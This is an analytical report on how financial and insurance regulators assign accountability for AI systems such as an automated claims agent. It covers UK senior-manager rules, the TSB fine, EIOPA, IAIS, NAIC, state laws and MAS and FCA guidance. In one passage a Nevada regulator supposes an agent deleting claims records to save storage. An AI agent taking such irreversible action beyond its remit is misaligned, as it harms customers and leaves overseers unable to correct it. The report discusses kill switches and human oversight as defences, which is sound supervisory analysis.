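### When three managers share one system

Several departments usually share responsibility for an AI claims agent. The claims director decides what it may pay or refuse, the technology chief runs the software and manages the supplier, and the chief risk officer oversees its validation. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that UK regulators have decided not to create a senior manager role for AI, so attention has turned to the chief operations function, which covers internal operations and technology.

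The PRA generally allows managers to share a responsibility, with each accountable for all of it, but not to split it so that each is accountable only for their own part. It makes an exception for the chief operations function, which an insurer may split among up to three people if the division is clear and leaves nothing out.

Suppose the supplier updates the agent's model. The technology team confirms that the new version runs, but the risk team, which validated the previous version, does not know about the change. The claims team then sees refusals rise and assumes that the agent is catching more fraud. Each team's manager can point to something that another manager should have done.

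The regulators can act against more than one of the three. Where several managers were responsible for activities in which a breach occurred, the PRA can consider action against one, some or all of them. It would judge each by what that person could reasonably have done. The technology chief could have tested the new version on a set of old claims, the risk officer could have required notice of updates, and the claims director could have had someone read a sample of the extra refusals.

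This prevents managers from escaping accountability simply because a colleague was also involved, but it does not ensure that anyone stops the agent on Monday. Sharing accountability may even make a stop less likely, if each of the three managers expects another to act. An insurer would do better to record in the map who must approve updates and to give one person clear authority to suspend the agent, even if all three remain accountable for their own areas.

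### The TSB case

The most useful precedent is a bank's IT migration that did not involve AI. In April 2018 TSB, a UK bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved its IT off a platform run by its former owner, Lloyds. The new platform was built by SABIS, the technology arm of TSB's Spanish parent, Sabadell. The data transferred successfully, but online, mobile, telephone and branch services failed. The disruption affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to resolve it.

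The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) concerns Carlos Abarca, the bank's chief information officer. He was responsible for the relationship with SABIS, which relied on other suppliers. About two weeks before the move, SABIS sent him a letter saying it was confident the platform would be ready. Some tests were unfinished, and most of the other suppliers' confirmations included caveats. Abarca then told the board in a single paragraph that SABIS was prepared and that he was satisfied its confirmation was reliable. The board's papers did not include the letter.

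The PRA found that he had relied too heavily on this assurance. He had not checked whether SABIS had examined its suppliers' confirmations critically, and he had not obtained updated confirmations before the final decision. Several services had already moved to the new platform and run into problems, but he had not ensured that TSB formally reassessed SABIS's ability to run the rest. In the PRA's view, contracts that complied with the outsourcing rules were not enough without adequate oversight of the work.

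The PRA calculated the fine from his relevant annual income of £777,356.86. It set the rate at 15% for seriousness, rounded the result and took off 30% because he settled early:

$$£777{,}356.86 \times 0.15 \approx £116{,}600$$

$$£116{,}600 \times 0.70 = £81{,}620$$

Abarca paid about 10.5% of a year's income. TSB paid the PRA and FCA a total of £48.65 million, according to the PRA. The PRA did not find that Abarca had acted dishonestly, deliberately or recklessly.

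The PRA's reasoning on oversight is convincing, because SABIS's letter was largely a forecast and Abarca knew that work remained. The link between his failings and the disruption is weaker. The direct causes were mainly faults in configuration, capacity and coding, and the PRA concluded only that his failings contributed. It did not need to prove that better assurance would have prevented the disruption, because the breach was the poor oversight itself.

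In the Abarca case, the PRA relied on Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2, which requires managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with the rules. Lawyers sometimes treat the case instead as an application of the duty of responsibility, which sets a similar test. Because Abarca settled, no tribunal examined the PRA's reasoning, so the case is a weaker precedent than a contested decision would be.

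Comsure's *Senior management responsibility* reports that the Upper Tribunal overturned a finding by the FCA's predecessor that John Pottage, a former chief executive, had been too slow to overhaul his firm's systems and controls. The case predates the present regime, but it shows that a regulator can lose a dispute over whether a senior manager took reasonable steps.

The TSB case suggests that when an insurer buys an AI claims agent, a supplier's assurance of accuracy will not protect a manager who accepts it without checking. Splitting responsibility will not protect the manager either, since Abarca split responsibility for outsourcing with another senior manager and the PRA still fined him for his part. The comparison is weaker for ongoing decisions. Abarca oversaw one project with a known launch date and could have demanded the missing test results. A claims director must oversee an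 agent every day, perhaps without access to the supplier's model, and may never reach a point where more evidence would settle whether to rely on it.

### How far the regime stretches

Mills's review for the FCA, which described the five human roles, also considers whether the regime can cope with more autonomous AI. No firm that contributed argued for changing the basic model. Mills concludes that the regime works well in the first three roles, where AI supports human decisions. Oversight becomes harder in the approver role. In the observer role, where the system acts within preset limits, the manager may struggle to show "meaningful human control".

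Mills warns that a regulator may be unable to identify who was responsible in practice, or that the responsible person may be unable to exercise real control. The second problem seems more serious. If a firm has completed its map of responsibilities properly, the regulator can find a name within minutes, but the name is of little use if that person could not have noticed the fault or stopped the system. Mills thinks that in the observer role, accountability remains clear but becomes harder to exercise.

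He recommends that the FCA clarify what reasonable steps mean for more autonomous systems and monitor whether the regime needs further changes. He also thinks that better assurance tools and less opaque models could ease the problem. These tools and models would help the claims director only if they gave usable warnings about the agent's decisions. An accurate explanation of one refusal would not reveal that the same error had affected 2,000 customers.

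Lawyers want more detail from the FCA. In January, *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* (Davidson, 2026) reported calls for the regulator to close gaps that could leave managers liable for AI failings. The FCA published examples of good and poor practice in October, but the lawyer David Rundle argued that they do little to clarify what it expects (*BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, Investment Week, 2026). In November the FCA reminded firms using AI agents that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers (*FCA warning on agentic AI*, Professional Adviser, 2026), but the reminder does not establish how much checking is enough.

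The Treasury plans to move much of the regime's detail out of statute and let the regulators write their own rules, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026). This could make it easier for the regulators to adapt the regime to AI.

In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent's actions in the same way as for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can face a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

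The comparison works well for the firm but is incomplete for individuals. The regulators can discipline a claims handler under the conduct rules, but not an AI agent. Replacing handlers with an agent therefore removes a layer of people who could answer for individual decisions, and leaves more responsibility with the managers above them.

### What other countries have

Australia has the closest equivalent. Its Financial Accountability Regime has applied to banks since March 2024 and to insurers and pension funds since March 2025. Firms register "accountable persons" with the regulators, and these people must take reasonable steps to prevent serious breaches of specified financial laws. The main difference is that the regime sets no direct fine for a manager who fails in these duties, but the firm must cut the manager's variable pay and the regulators can disqualify them. Firms must generally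 hold back at least 40% of an accountable person's variable pay for four years, which would be at least A$200,000 of a A$500,000 bonus.

Singapore relies on guidelines instead. Since September 2021, MAS has expected firms to identify the senior managers responsible for core functions, make sure they are suitable and hold them responsible for their staff's conduct. Failing to follow the guidelines is not an offence in itself, but it can affect how MAS assesses the firm's risk. An insurer in Singapore could produce much the same map of responsibilities as one in London, though with weaker legal enforcement.

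Since 2017, Hong Kong's securities regulator has required the firms it licenses to name a "manager-in-charge" for each of eight core functions, including information technology. This requirement created no new personal offence, and the regulator relies on its existing powers to discipline people who manage licensed firms. Insurers fall under a separate authority, which approves the heads of control functions such as risk management and compliance.

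The United States has no general equivalent. Narrower laws hold individuals accountable, such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' financial reports. New York's financial regulator requires firms to file a yearly cybersecurity declaration signed by their top executive and their information security chief. Federal bank regulators can also fine or ban bank officers for misconduct. In 2020 John Stumpf, the former chief executive of Wells Fargo, accepted a lifetime ban from banking and a $17.5 million penalty over the bank's sales practices.

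Stumpf's penalty was far larger than Abarca's, so the lack of a UK-style regime has not always meant leniency. But a UK insurer has to decide who is responsible for its claims agent before anything goes wrong, whereas a US regulator may have to work this out afterwards from emails and organisation charts.

### Is the named person a scapegoat?

The case for naming someone is that a fine on the firm falls mainly on its shareholders, and an executive who gains from rapid automation may treat it as a cost of business. Mills argues that personal accountability could restrain firms that would otherwise pursue growth at all costs in a technological race. The FCA calls disciplinary action against individuals one of its key tools of deterrence in *DEPP 6.2 Deciding whether to take action*. A claims director who may have to defend an AI agent personally has a reason to ask about its refusals before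 launch. Only studies of how managers behaved under the regime can test this argument about incentives.

One objection to naming a responsible person is that they may be blamed for an error they could not have prevented. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A claims director did not train the model, may not be allowed to inspect it and cannot read 80,000 decisions a year. HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports complaints that it is unduly burdensome to hold managers accountable for AI systems they do not fully understand. The FCA replied that it is reasonable to expect senior managers to have some understanding of these systems.

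Directors have never known why every handler refused every claim. They manage by setting limits, reading samples and following up complaints, and they can do the same with an AI agent. The law also protects managers, because the regulator must prove its case and judge what was reasonable at the time. Under the statutory test, a bad outcome alone does not make a manager guilty of misconduct. Mills takes a broader view, writing that individuals remain accountable for outcomes even where parts of a model's behaviour lie outside their direct control.

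Another, more demanding reply is that a director who cannot control an agent that refuses claims on its own has a reason not to delegate the decision to it. The director can limit the agent to recommending refusals, or not use it at all. On this view, a director who delegates the decision anyway is not a scapegoat.

The reply fails if the director had no such choice. Suppose the chief executive bought the agent to cut costs, the board approved it, and the claims director's written objections had no effect. The PRA says it considers which alternatives were open to a manager and how their responsibilities related to those of others, so the objections should count in the director's favour. But the director would still face an investigation, and the outcome would depend on a regulator's judgement. The fairest remedy is to make whoever can restrict or stop the agent answerable for it. If only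 the chief executive can do that, the chief executive's statement of responsibilities should include the agent.

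## What do insurance supervisors require when AI underwrites or handles claims?

Insurance supervisors in the EU and the United States hold insurers responsible for their AI, but mostly let insurers decide which claims a human must see. The clearest exceptions are in American health insurance, where several states allow only a clinician to deny coverage for treatment as medically unnecessary. Unlike UK regulators, these supervisors rarely ask insurers to name one manager who is accountable for an AI system.

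### Pricing and claims under EU law

The EU's AI Act classifies one core insurance activity as high-risk: assessing risks and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. A health insurer whose AI sets premiums must assign trained people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and assess its effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The system's developer has further duties on data quality, testing and technical documentation. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

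The Act as adopted in 2024 set these high-risk duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as insurance pricing. The separate duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system starts on 2 August 2026.

EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) covers insurers' other AI systems, apart from practices that the Act bans, so it applies to both the motor insurer's claims agent and a system that decides life insurance claims. A good argument for treating life and health pricing separately from claims is that unfair pricing can shut people out of that insurance altogether. The division still looks odd from a customer's point of view, because someone who gets a high quote for life cover can usually try another insurer, but a widow whose claim is refused cannot buy cover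 for a death that has already happened.

Some pricing models may fall outside the Act because the Commission's guidelines do not count certain systems based on long-established methods, such as linear and logistic regression, as AI. These models are still supervised. EIOPA points out that insurance law already requires proportionate controls on all mathematical models.

### How EIOPA scales its demands

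EIOPA expects an insurer to assess each system's likely impact and choose controls to match. The assessment should consider how many customers the system affects, whether they are vulnerable, how sensitive the data are and how far the system acts on its own. It should also consider whether the type of insurance is compulsory or important for financial inclusion. To assess prudential risk, the insurer should ask whether a failure could interrupt its business or damage its finances.

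The motor claims agent would rate high on most of these criteria. It decides 80,000 claims a year without a human, it deals with customers directly, and the law generally requires drivers to have motor insurance. A tool that helped staff find clauses in old policies would rate low on nearly all of them, and EIOPA would expect very little of an insurer that used it. But EIOPA gives no weights or thresholds, so two insurers could rate the same agent differently, and a supervisor would have to argue with each insurer about how it reached its rating.

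An insurer can also strengthen one control to compensate for a weakness in another. EIOPA accepts that nobody can fully explain how some systems that read images, video or text reach their results. If there is no suitable alternative, the insurer may make up for the lack of explanation with better data governance or more human oversight. The claims agent reads photographs of damaged cars, so its insurer could probably use this option.

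For decisions the agent makes alone, human oversight would mostly mean reading a sample afterwards. Suppose that a handler reads a random 1% of the agent's 10,000 refusals, or 100 letters. If 500 of the refusals rest on a misread exclusion, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{100} \approx 99\%$$

If only 20 refusals are wrong, the chance falls to about 18%:

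$$1 - (1 - 0.002)^{100} \approx 18\%$$

Sampling finds widespread faults well but often misses rare ones, and when a faulty case is sampled, the handler still has to recognise the mistake. An insurer that relied on oversight to compensate for an unexplainable system would benefit from adding cases that are more likely to be wrong, such as large refusals and disputed decisions.

### Responsibility, records and explanations

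The insurer remains responsible for an AI system even if another company built it. EIOPA makes the board responsible for the overall use of AI and expects board members to know enough about where the firm uses it and what could go wrong. Compliance and audit staff check that the use is lawful, and actuaries control the systems in their own area. An insurer may appoint an AI officer or outsource some of the oversight work, but it remains responsible for that work.

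EIOPA asks for trained staff, escalation procedures and limits that keep a system working as intended, but not for prior approval of any particular decision. EU data protection law comes closer to requiring that. It restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, and where it allows them under a contract, the person can demand that a human intervene. In the EU, the customer whose £20,000 theft claim the agent refused could probably use this right if she knew about it.

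EIOPA expects insurers to keep enough information about training data, testing data and methods for someone to trace and reproduce a system's results. An annex lists examples of these records for higher-risk uses, including the reasons for choosing AI, the staff involved, the code and the level of performance the insurer considers satisfactory. For high-impact uses, the examples also include the training data and the random seeds, the starting numbers that let an engineer repeat a training run exactly.

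An insurer that built its claims agent on a model from OpenAI could not keep such records, because it would not have the training data or the seeds. The annex allows for this by accepting other measures that keep the system auditable. EIOPA took the examples from a 2021 expert report, which predates most insurers' use of generative AI, and offers them only as illustrations. They also deal mainly with how the model was built, but to reopen the theft claim properly, the insurer would need to know which policy wording the agent read and what it concluded about the keys.

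EIOPA expects supervisors and auditors to be able to get a comprehensive account of how the system works, and customers who ask to get a simple account of how the AI influenced any decision that materially affected them. For the theft claim, a useful answer would tell the claimant that the agent treated keys in the hall as keys left in the car. An accurate list of the data the agent used would help her much less, because she could not tell from it what to dispute.

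### The international paper

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) sets international insurance standards and has members from more than 200 jurisdictions. Its *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025) advises supervisors on applying its existing Insurance Core Principles to AI. EIOPA aligned its Opinion with IAIS's work, so the two documents have much in common, including an emphasis on proportionality and on the insurer's responsibility for outside suppliers.

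IAIS gives more guidance on how insurers can lose control of an AI system after launch. A data scientist may be responsible for the system at first, but responsibility may need to move to the claims department as the system adapts to new information. IAIS suggests a written table of who is responsible at each stage, with a formal handover. It also warns that a model that recalibrates itself can drift from the version the insurer last approved. The people overseeing the model should be independent of its developers.

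Insurers often have limited access to the code and training data of systems they buy. IAIS therefore suggests contract terms on audits, performance and model updates, and asks insurers to consider "kill switches" that stop a system under preset conditions. The motor insurer might have its agent stop refusing claims if refusals doubled within a day. Like a daily cap on payments, this switch would not be triggered by a fault that left the daily total unchanged.

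IAIS wants an AI system to fail safely or pass a case to a human when the case falls outside the system's intended scope. This is the closest the paper comes to requiring a human for particular claims, though it works only if the system detects that the case is unusual. IAIS also recommends event logs of all meaningful activity, which would be more useful for reopening a single claim than records of the model's training.

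Explaining refusals is especially important because the Core Principles already require insurers to handle claims in a timely, fair and transparent way. IAIS suggests tools such as SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a model's result. For example, SHAP could show that a claim's date and location raised its fraud score. IAIS acknowledges that such tools have limitations, including with generative AI, and suggests using a simpler model where the risks are high.

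### Does the guidance add burdens?

During the consultation, which ran from November 2024 to February 2025, insurers and intermediaries complained that the draft focused too much on risks and created requirements that would raise costs and slow adoption, according to the summary in IAIS's *Resolution of public consultation comments on draft Application Paper* (2025). GFIA (2025), the global federation of insurers' associations, warned that overly prescriptive guidance could quickly become obsolete. A federation of insurance intermediaries said that many of its members are very small firms and that supervisors should not simply copy guidance written for large insurers.

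IAIS replied that the paper is guidance, not a checklist, and contains no new standards. It added a section on proportionality, gave more space to AI's benefits and clarified that the paper focuses on systems with some autonomy or ability to adapt, which excludes traditional mathematical models. It kept the broad definition of AI, which some respondents had wanted to narrow. ForHumanity, in contrast, had complained that the draft did not require independent audits. IAIS gave it much the same reply, that the paper sets no new requirements.

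The reply is correct about the paper's legal force but doesn't fully answer the complaint about cost. IAIS tells supervisors that they "should require" insurers to be able to explain AI outcomes meaningfully. If a supervisor follows that advice, insurers will have to spend money, even if the duty behind it is old. Much of the work for the claims agent is hard to call an extra burden, since an insurer would be reckless to let it refuse 10,000 claims without testing it or keeping a log. The complaint is stronger for a five-person broker using a bought-in chatbot. The broker's workload depends on whether its national supervisor takes proportionality seriously.

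National supervisors outside Europe and the US are also addressing AI. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, which supervises insurers as well as banks, has issued a guidance note on AI that reportedly classes claims as high-impact. India took a step towards rules in 2026 by setting up a working group, which doesn't itself impose any duty on insurers.

### The US model bulletin

In the United States, each state supervises its own insurance market, and the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) drafts common texts that states can adopt. Its December 2023 model bulletin on AI interprets existing law. InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'* reported that the bulletin is neither a model law nor a regulation.

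Supervisors mainly expect insurers to have a written AI programme. Quarles' *Nearly Half of States Have Now Adopted NAIC Model Bulletin* (2025) lists the programme's contents as governance, notice to consumers, risk management, control of vendors and responses to regulators' questions. The bulletin makes senior management responsible for the programme and answerable to the board. Under the bulletin, how strong the controls should be depends partly on how involved humans are in the final decision, but it does not require a human to make any decision.

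The bulletin gets most of its force from the laws it interprets. Wisconsin's version, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (Office of the Commissioner of Insurance, 2025), cites the state's rules on unfair marketing and on settling claims, and states that they apply however insurers reach a decision. If the claims agent wrongly refused a theft claim in Wisconsin, the regulator could ask whether the insurer had investigated and settled the claim as the ordinary rules require, without having to prove a fault in the software.

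NAIC (2026) lists 24 states and the District of Columbia as having adopted the bulletin by 1 May 2026. Adoption has slowed sharply, and only Hawaii has joined since Wisconsin did in March 2025. California, Colorado, New York and Texas have their own rules or guidance. The other 22 states have neither the bulletin nor their own rules or guidance. Insurers there must still obey general insurance law, but they have less guidance on how the regulator would apply it to AI.

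States can also add to the NAIC's model bulletin. Connecticut requires a yearly certification that is not in the NAIC's version, as Day Pitney's *Connecticut Insurance Department Adopts NAIC Model AI Bulletin* (2024) explains. In December 2026 the state proposed that insurers also have mechanisms to halt unauthorised AI actions, as Rodriguez (2026) reported in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*. International guidance suggests such a kill switch, and the proposal would make it something Connecticut expects of its insurers.

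### Examining what insurers actually do

A written programme is weak evidence that an insurer controls its AI, so the NAIC has been developing a tool for examiners, now called the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*. Fenwick's *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States* describes the tool's four parts, which cover how much AI the insurer uses, how the insurer governs it, the details of its high-risk systems and the data they use. If examiners ask for the number of decisions as well as the number of systems, the first part could supply the exposure figures that industry surveys lack.

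Twelve states began testing the tool in March 2026, including Florida and Louisiana, which had not adopted the bulletin. Some states used it in examinations they had already planned, and others sent it out as a separate questionnaire, according to minutes from August (NAIC, 2026). The pilot was due to run through September, and regulators aimed to adopt a final version of the tool at their autumn meeting. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported that the pilot's scope had widened, which makes sense because older predictive models can also affect prices and claims.

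Trade groups heavily criticised the pilot before it began, Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. States planned to rely on their examination powers, and Mondaq's *What to Do If You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* warned insurers that participation could be mandatory in some states.

At the August meeting, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a rating agency that specialises in insurers, suggested what examiners should look for. He put agents that route and pay claims among the systems that need the strongest controls. He said an insurer should be able to show that it had tested the agent's permissions, logged its actions and given someone the authority to override it. He also wanted to see an actual case in which a person had challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. The last request seems particularly useful, because an insurer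 can easily write an oversight policy that nobody acts on.

Imsirovic said that when he asked insurers about governance, their most consistent answer was that a human is in the loop. He had mostly heard this in conversation and had seen little documentation. AM Best does not collect this information formally, so his account is an informed impression, but it suggests that examiners will often have to ask for proof. He also said that AI agents were mostly still in early pilots, which fits EIOPA's survey of European insurers.

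An examiner who approves a model may miss later changes in what the model can do. Imsirovic cited tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models did 59% better at simulated cyberattacks when given ten times the computing budget, with no retraining. An insurer could also give its claims agent new tools or wider permissions without changing the model, and records that track only the model's version would not show the difference.

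Gennady Stolyarov, a Nevada regulator, raised the concern that AI agents could do lasting damage. An employee can correct a chatbot that misinforms a customer, but an insurer might never repair the damage if an agent deleted its claims records to save storage space. Most of the bulletin's consumer-protection criteria would not detect this risk, so examiners have good reason to ask what an agent can access as well as what it decides.

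### Colorado's rules on discrimination

Colorado's rules are stricter than the NAIC's model bulletin. A 2021 state law bars insurers from using outside consumer data, such as credit scores or shopping habits, or models that rely on such data, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and other protected characteristics. A binding regulation followed in November 2023, at first for life insurers only. InsureReinsure's *NAIC Model Bulletin on the Use of AI Systems by Insurers Adopted* (2024) described it as more prescriptive than the NAIC's text. Amendments in force since 15 October 2025 extended it to private motor and health insurers.

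Insurers covered by the regulation must have a governance framework that the board oversees, keep an inventory of the relevant data and models, and document how they test for unfair discrimination. These duties might not apply to the claims agent if it read only the policy, the claim form and photographs, because it would not be using outside consumer data. If the insurer added a fraud score built from shopping records, the regulation would probably apply.

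The regulation largely leaves the testing method to the insurer. In 2023 Colorado also published a draft that specified a test for life insurers. Since insurers generally do not know applicants' race, they would estimate it from names and addresses. They would then compare approval rates, and a statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points would trigger further tests to find which data caused the gap.

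Suppose that an insurer approves 90% of 10,000 applicants it estimates to be white and 84% of 1,000 it estimates to be Black. Leaving aside the draft's adjustments for factors such as age, the standard error of the six-point gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.84 \times 0.16}{1{,}000}} \approx 0.012$$

The gap is five times its standard error, so it is significant and the insurer must investigate. With a tenth as many applicants in each group, the standard error would be about 3.8 points, and the same gap would not be significant at the usual 5% level. A small insurer could therefore pass with a disparity that a large one would have to investigate. Pooling several years of applications would reduce this problem.

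Even a significant gap does not prove unfair treatment. EIOPA's annex notes that some measures of group fairness can conflict with actuarial fairness, the principle that people with the same risk pay the same price. If a serious illness is more common in one group, an insurer that assesses health accurately will approve a smaller share of that group. The test is valuable mainly because it forces the insurer to find out whether the gap comes from a legitimate health factor or from something like a shopping habit that stands in for race.

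### Refusals that need a clinician

Several US states bar AI from denying care on grounds of medical necessity. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny, delay or change care on those grounds. An AI tool may help with the review, but it must take account of the patient's own medical history and cannot rely only on data about groups. When an insurer refuses a doctor's request, it must also give the doctor the name and telephone number of the professional responsible.

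The exact wording of each state's law affects how much AI can influence a refusal. Nebraska forbids insurers to use an AI algorithm as the sole basis for refusing a treatment request. A reviewer who briefly considered the file and agreed with the algorithm might satisfy that law. Texas bars the organisations that review treatment requests from using an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part, though they may use one for administrative work. Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent judgement.

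These laws restrict refusals but generally leave insurers free to automate approvals. This is sensible because a delayed operation can do harm that a later payment doesn't undo. But the laws don't ensure that the clinician has time to consider each refusal. A doctor might sign 60 an hour, and lawsuits over automated denials have partly concerned such rushed reviews.

Some legislators want to go further. *CT bill would prohibit AI use by health insurers* (Villalonga-Vivoni, 2025) describes a Connecticut proposal to bar health insurers from using AI to determine patient care. A total ban would also rule out quick automated approvals, so patients could wait longer for care that nobody disputes.

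None of these laws would help the customer with the stolen car, because the refusal of her claim depends on a contract rather than medical judgement. The table compares the main documents.

| Document | Who is accountable | Decisions that need a human | What the insurer should record | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (life and health pricing) | The developer and the insurer, each for its own duties | None specified, but trained people must oversee the system | System logs and an assessment of effects on rights | Yes, from the date the high-risk duties apply |
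| EIOPA Opinion (most other uses) | The insurer, with the board responsible for overall use | None specified | Data and methods, in more detail for higher-risk uses | No, but it interprets binding insurance law |
| IAIS paper | The insurer's board and senior management | None specified, but uncertain cases may go to a human | Data sources, changes to models and event logs | No |
| NAIC model bulletin | The insurer, with senior management answerable to the board | None specified | A written AI programme and evidence of its controls | No, but the laws behind it do |
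| Colorado regulation | The insurer, with board oversight | None specified | An inventory of data and models, and tests for discrimination | Yes, for life, private motor and health insurers using outside consumer data |
| California law on medical necessity | The health insurer and the clinician who decides | Denying, delaying or changing care as medically unnecessary | Review procedures and the clinical reasons for a refusal | Yes |

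## What do banking and cross-sector supervisors require?

Supervisors in Singapore, the UK and the United States mostly apply general duties on governance and risk to AI, and they hold the regulated firm responsible even if another company built the system. They differ most over AI agents. Singapore's new guidelines cover agents, while the US banking agencies left agents out of their guidance on models. The UK's FCA is using examples to explain how its existing rules apply.

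### Singapore's guidelines

MAS issued its Guidelines on AI Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists the main expectations: institutions should set clear accountability for AI risks, manage those risks throughout a system's life, control third-party AI, and keep their effort in proportion to the risk.

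Tan (2026) reported in *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* that the board and senior management must set the firm's policies, procedures and risk appetite, meaning how much risk it will accept. For the motor insurer's claims agent, a useful risk appetite would include a number, because managers could not measure the agent's decisions against a phrase like "low appetite for AI risk". The board might, for example, accept one wrong refusal in 200 and tell managers to stop the agent from refusing claims if checks showed a higher rate.

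MAS consulted on a draft from November 2025 to January 2026. The draft called for firm-wide inventories of the AI systems in use, risk assessments, and controls ranging from data management to testing and human oversight, according to MLex's *Singapore proposes AI risk management guidelines for financial institutions* (2025). Compiling an inventory is hard because suppliers add AI to software that firms already own. If an update adds automatic summaries to an insurer's document system, claims handlers may start relying on AI that nobody at the insurer chose to buy.

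Firms then rate the risk of each use. In the draft, MAS proposed basing the rating on the impact of the use, the complexity of the technology and how far the firm relies on it. Fintech News Singapore reported that controls should be proportionate to the rating. As under EIOPA's criteria, the claims agent would rate high, while a tool that summarises garage reports for a handler would rate lower because the handler can read the original. But if the insurer later passes the same summaries to the claims agent, a mistake in one can lead directly to a refusal. The insurer therefore has to rate the tool again for each new use, even if the software has not changed.

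Firms should meet Sections 3 and 4 of the guidelines, on oversight and risk management systems, from 7 October 2027. They should meet Sections 5 and 6, on controls over a system's life cycle and the firm's capability to manage AI, by 7 October 2028. In the draft, testing and human oversight were life-cycle controls. If the final text does the same, an insurer could have a board policy for its claims agent a year before MAS expects full controls on the agent. This order makes sense for a bank with hundreds of systems to list and rate, but a careful insurer whose agent is already refusing claims would put that agent's controls in place sooner.

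MAS also plans to consult in 2027 on what further guidance firms need for agentic AI. Until then, it is relying on the industry for practical detail. In March 2026 it published a handbook with case studies, written with a consortium of 24 financial firms and other organisations. *MAS’ Future of Finance Institute starts operations with AI focus* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS opened the institute in November and that its tasks include developing good practices for deploying agents. SAFR, the checkpoint design described earlier, also came from this approach.

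### The FCA's examples of good and poor practice

The FCA published its first set of examples on 19 October 2026 and updated it on 1 December. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) takes its examples from the regulator's contact with industry, its supervisory work and its AI Lab, which helps firms test systems. In a summary in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins says the FCA designed the paper to help firms apply existing rules.

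The FCA's head of cross-cutting policy, Alex Smith, said in June that the regulator was discussing governance, model testing, customer outcomes and explainability with firms (FOW, 2026). The table gives invented examples of what poor and better practice on those subjects might look like for the claims agent.

| Subject | Poor practice | Better practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | A committee approves the agent and never discusses it again | A manager reviews its refusals every month and can lower its limits |
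| Model testing | The insurer accepts the supplier's accuracy figure | The insurer tests the agent on its own past claims |
| Customer outcomes | Managers track only speed and cost per claim | They also track complaints and reversed refusals |
| Explainability | The refusal letter cites "policy terms" | The letter quotes the exclusion and explains how it applies |

One of the FCA's warnings concerns "overreliance" on AI providers, as O’Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers*, reported. Suppose a supplier tells the motor insurer that its agent gets 1% of claims wrong. The insurer runs the agent on 400 of its own past claims and finds 12 errors, or 3%. If the true rate were 1%, it would expect about four errors, and the chance of finding 12 or more would be

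$$P(X \geq 12) \approx 0.001, \qquad X \sim \text{Poisson}(4)$$

The supplier may have honestly measured accuracy on simpler policies or clearer photographs. The difference still matters to customers, because over the 80,000 claims that the agent decides alone each year, a 3% error rate means 2,400 wrong decisions instead of 800.

The FCA followed on 24 November with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. The FCA does not normally supervise the last two groups, but UK law generally requires anyone who gives regulated investment advice or arranges investments as a business to have FCA authorisation, and it restricts who may promote investments. A technology company whose agent recommended a particular fund to a UK saver could therefore need authorisation, even if it saw itself as only a software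 business. In October the FCA had urged AI providers to clarify the limits of their chatbots' financial guidance, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026).

An agent that moves a customer's savings would clearly be following poor practice if it asked for a single open-ended permission to "optimise" the money, instead of asking for specific limits and letting the customer cancel the permission in one step.

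### Why the FCA won't write AI-specific rules

The FCA told Parliament's Treasury Committee that its approach would remain technology-neutral, principles-based and focused on outcomes, according to BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services*. The FCA relies on the senior manager rules, its rules about keeping services running, and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Addleshaw Goddard also cites the PRA's model risk management statement for banks, SS1/23, and the rules on outsourcing.

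According to WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), the FCA does not consider a firm's inability to explain its AI system an excuse for breaching these duties. If the claims agent refuses valid theft claims, the insurer has treated those customers badly even if no one can explain why the model misread the exclusion.

The usual argument against AI-specific rules is that they would soon be out of date. A guide by the vendor GLACIS (2026) quotes a statement that the technology "evolves every three to six months", which makes prescriptive rules impractical. Technology-neutral rules also avoid disputes about what counts as AI.

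In January 2026 the Treasury Committee concluded that the authorities' "wait-and-see" approach was exposing consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. It asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of 2026 on consumer protection rules and on what senior managers must do. The October and November papers came out before that deadline, though at least one lawyer found the October one too vague about managers' duties.

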